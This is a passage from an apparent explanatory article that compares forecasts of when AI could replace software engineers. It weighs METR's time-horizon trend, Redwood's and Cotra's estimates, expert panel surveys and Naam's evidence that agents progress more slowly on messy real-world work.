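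Redwood's other main argument has held up less well. Redwood extrapolated METR's trend to a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May. Redwood also expected AI to speed up engineering considerably before AI had much effect on overall progress. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Redwood now expects faster progress than it did.

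Some of the latest dates are for milestones much broader than replacing a company's coders. In a debate on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May on when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 2047. AI must meet this standard even in the occupation where it is weakest, so it could replace software engineers long before those dates. The panel answered before much of the year's progress, including what METR's report documents.

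The best recent evidence for slower progress in software itself comes from AI companies' own work. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that agents complete much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark-based forecasts suggest. From June to October, the length of tasks that agents inside OpenAI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Naam says the gap is growing, whereas Redwood estimated in the spring that it was a factor of two or three and not growing quickly.

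Four months is a short period, and engineers may have given agents messier work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published comparable figures. So OpenAI's agents may be improving slowly at ordinary work while Anthropic's models improve quickly on benchmarks. But that would weaken the case for using METR's estimate to predict when AI will replace engineers, since METR also measures performance on well-specified tasks.

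### Why informed people disagree

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI's progress on well-specified tasks carries over to the rest of the job. Lifland and colleagues expect AI's research taste to keep improving, and if they are right, the remaining human work could disappear quickly. In Naam's data, AI appears to be improving much more slowly on messy work. A forecaster who believes this could accept every benchmark result of 2026 and still expect companies to need expert engineers in the 2030s.

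Forecasters also disagree about whether faster research will keep speeding itself up. Cotra calculates that if it does, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But in her model, algorithmic progress speeds up only with the square root of labour, so raising researchers' uplift from 10x to 20x would speed it up by about 40%, unless they also had more compute for experiments. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and said it wasn't confident.

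Forecasters also mean different things by "replacing engineers". A company could reach the Automated Coder milestone in 2027 and still hire expert engineers several years later, because AI might do some necessary part of the job badly.
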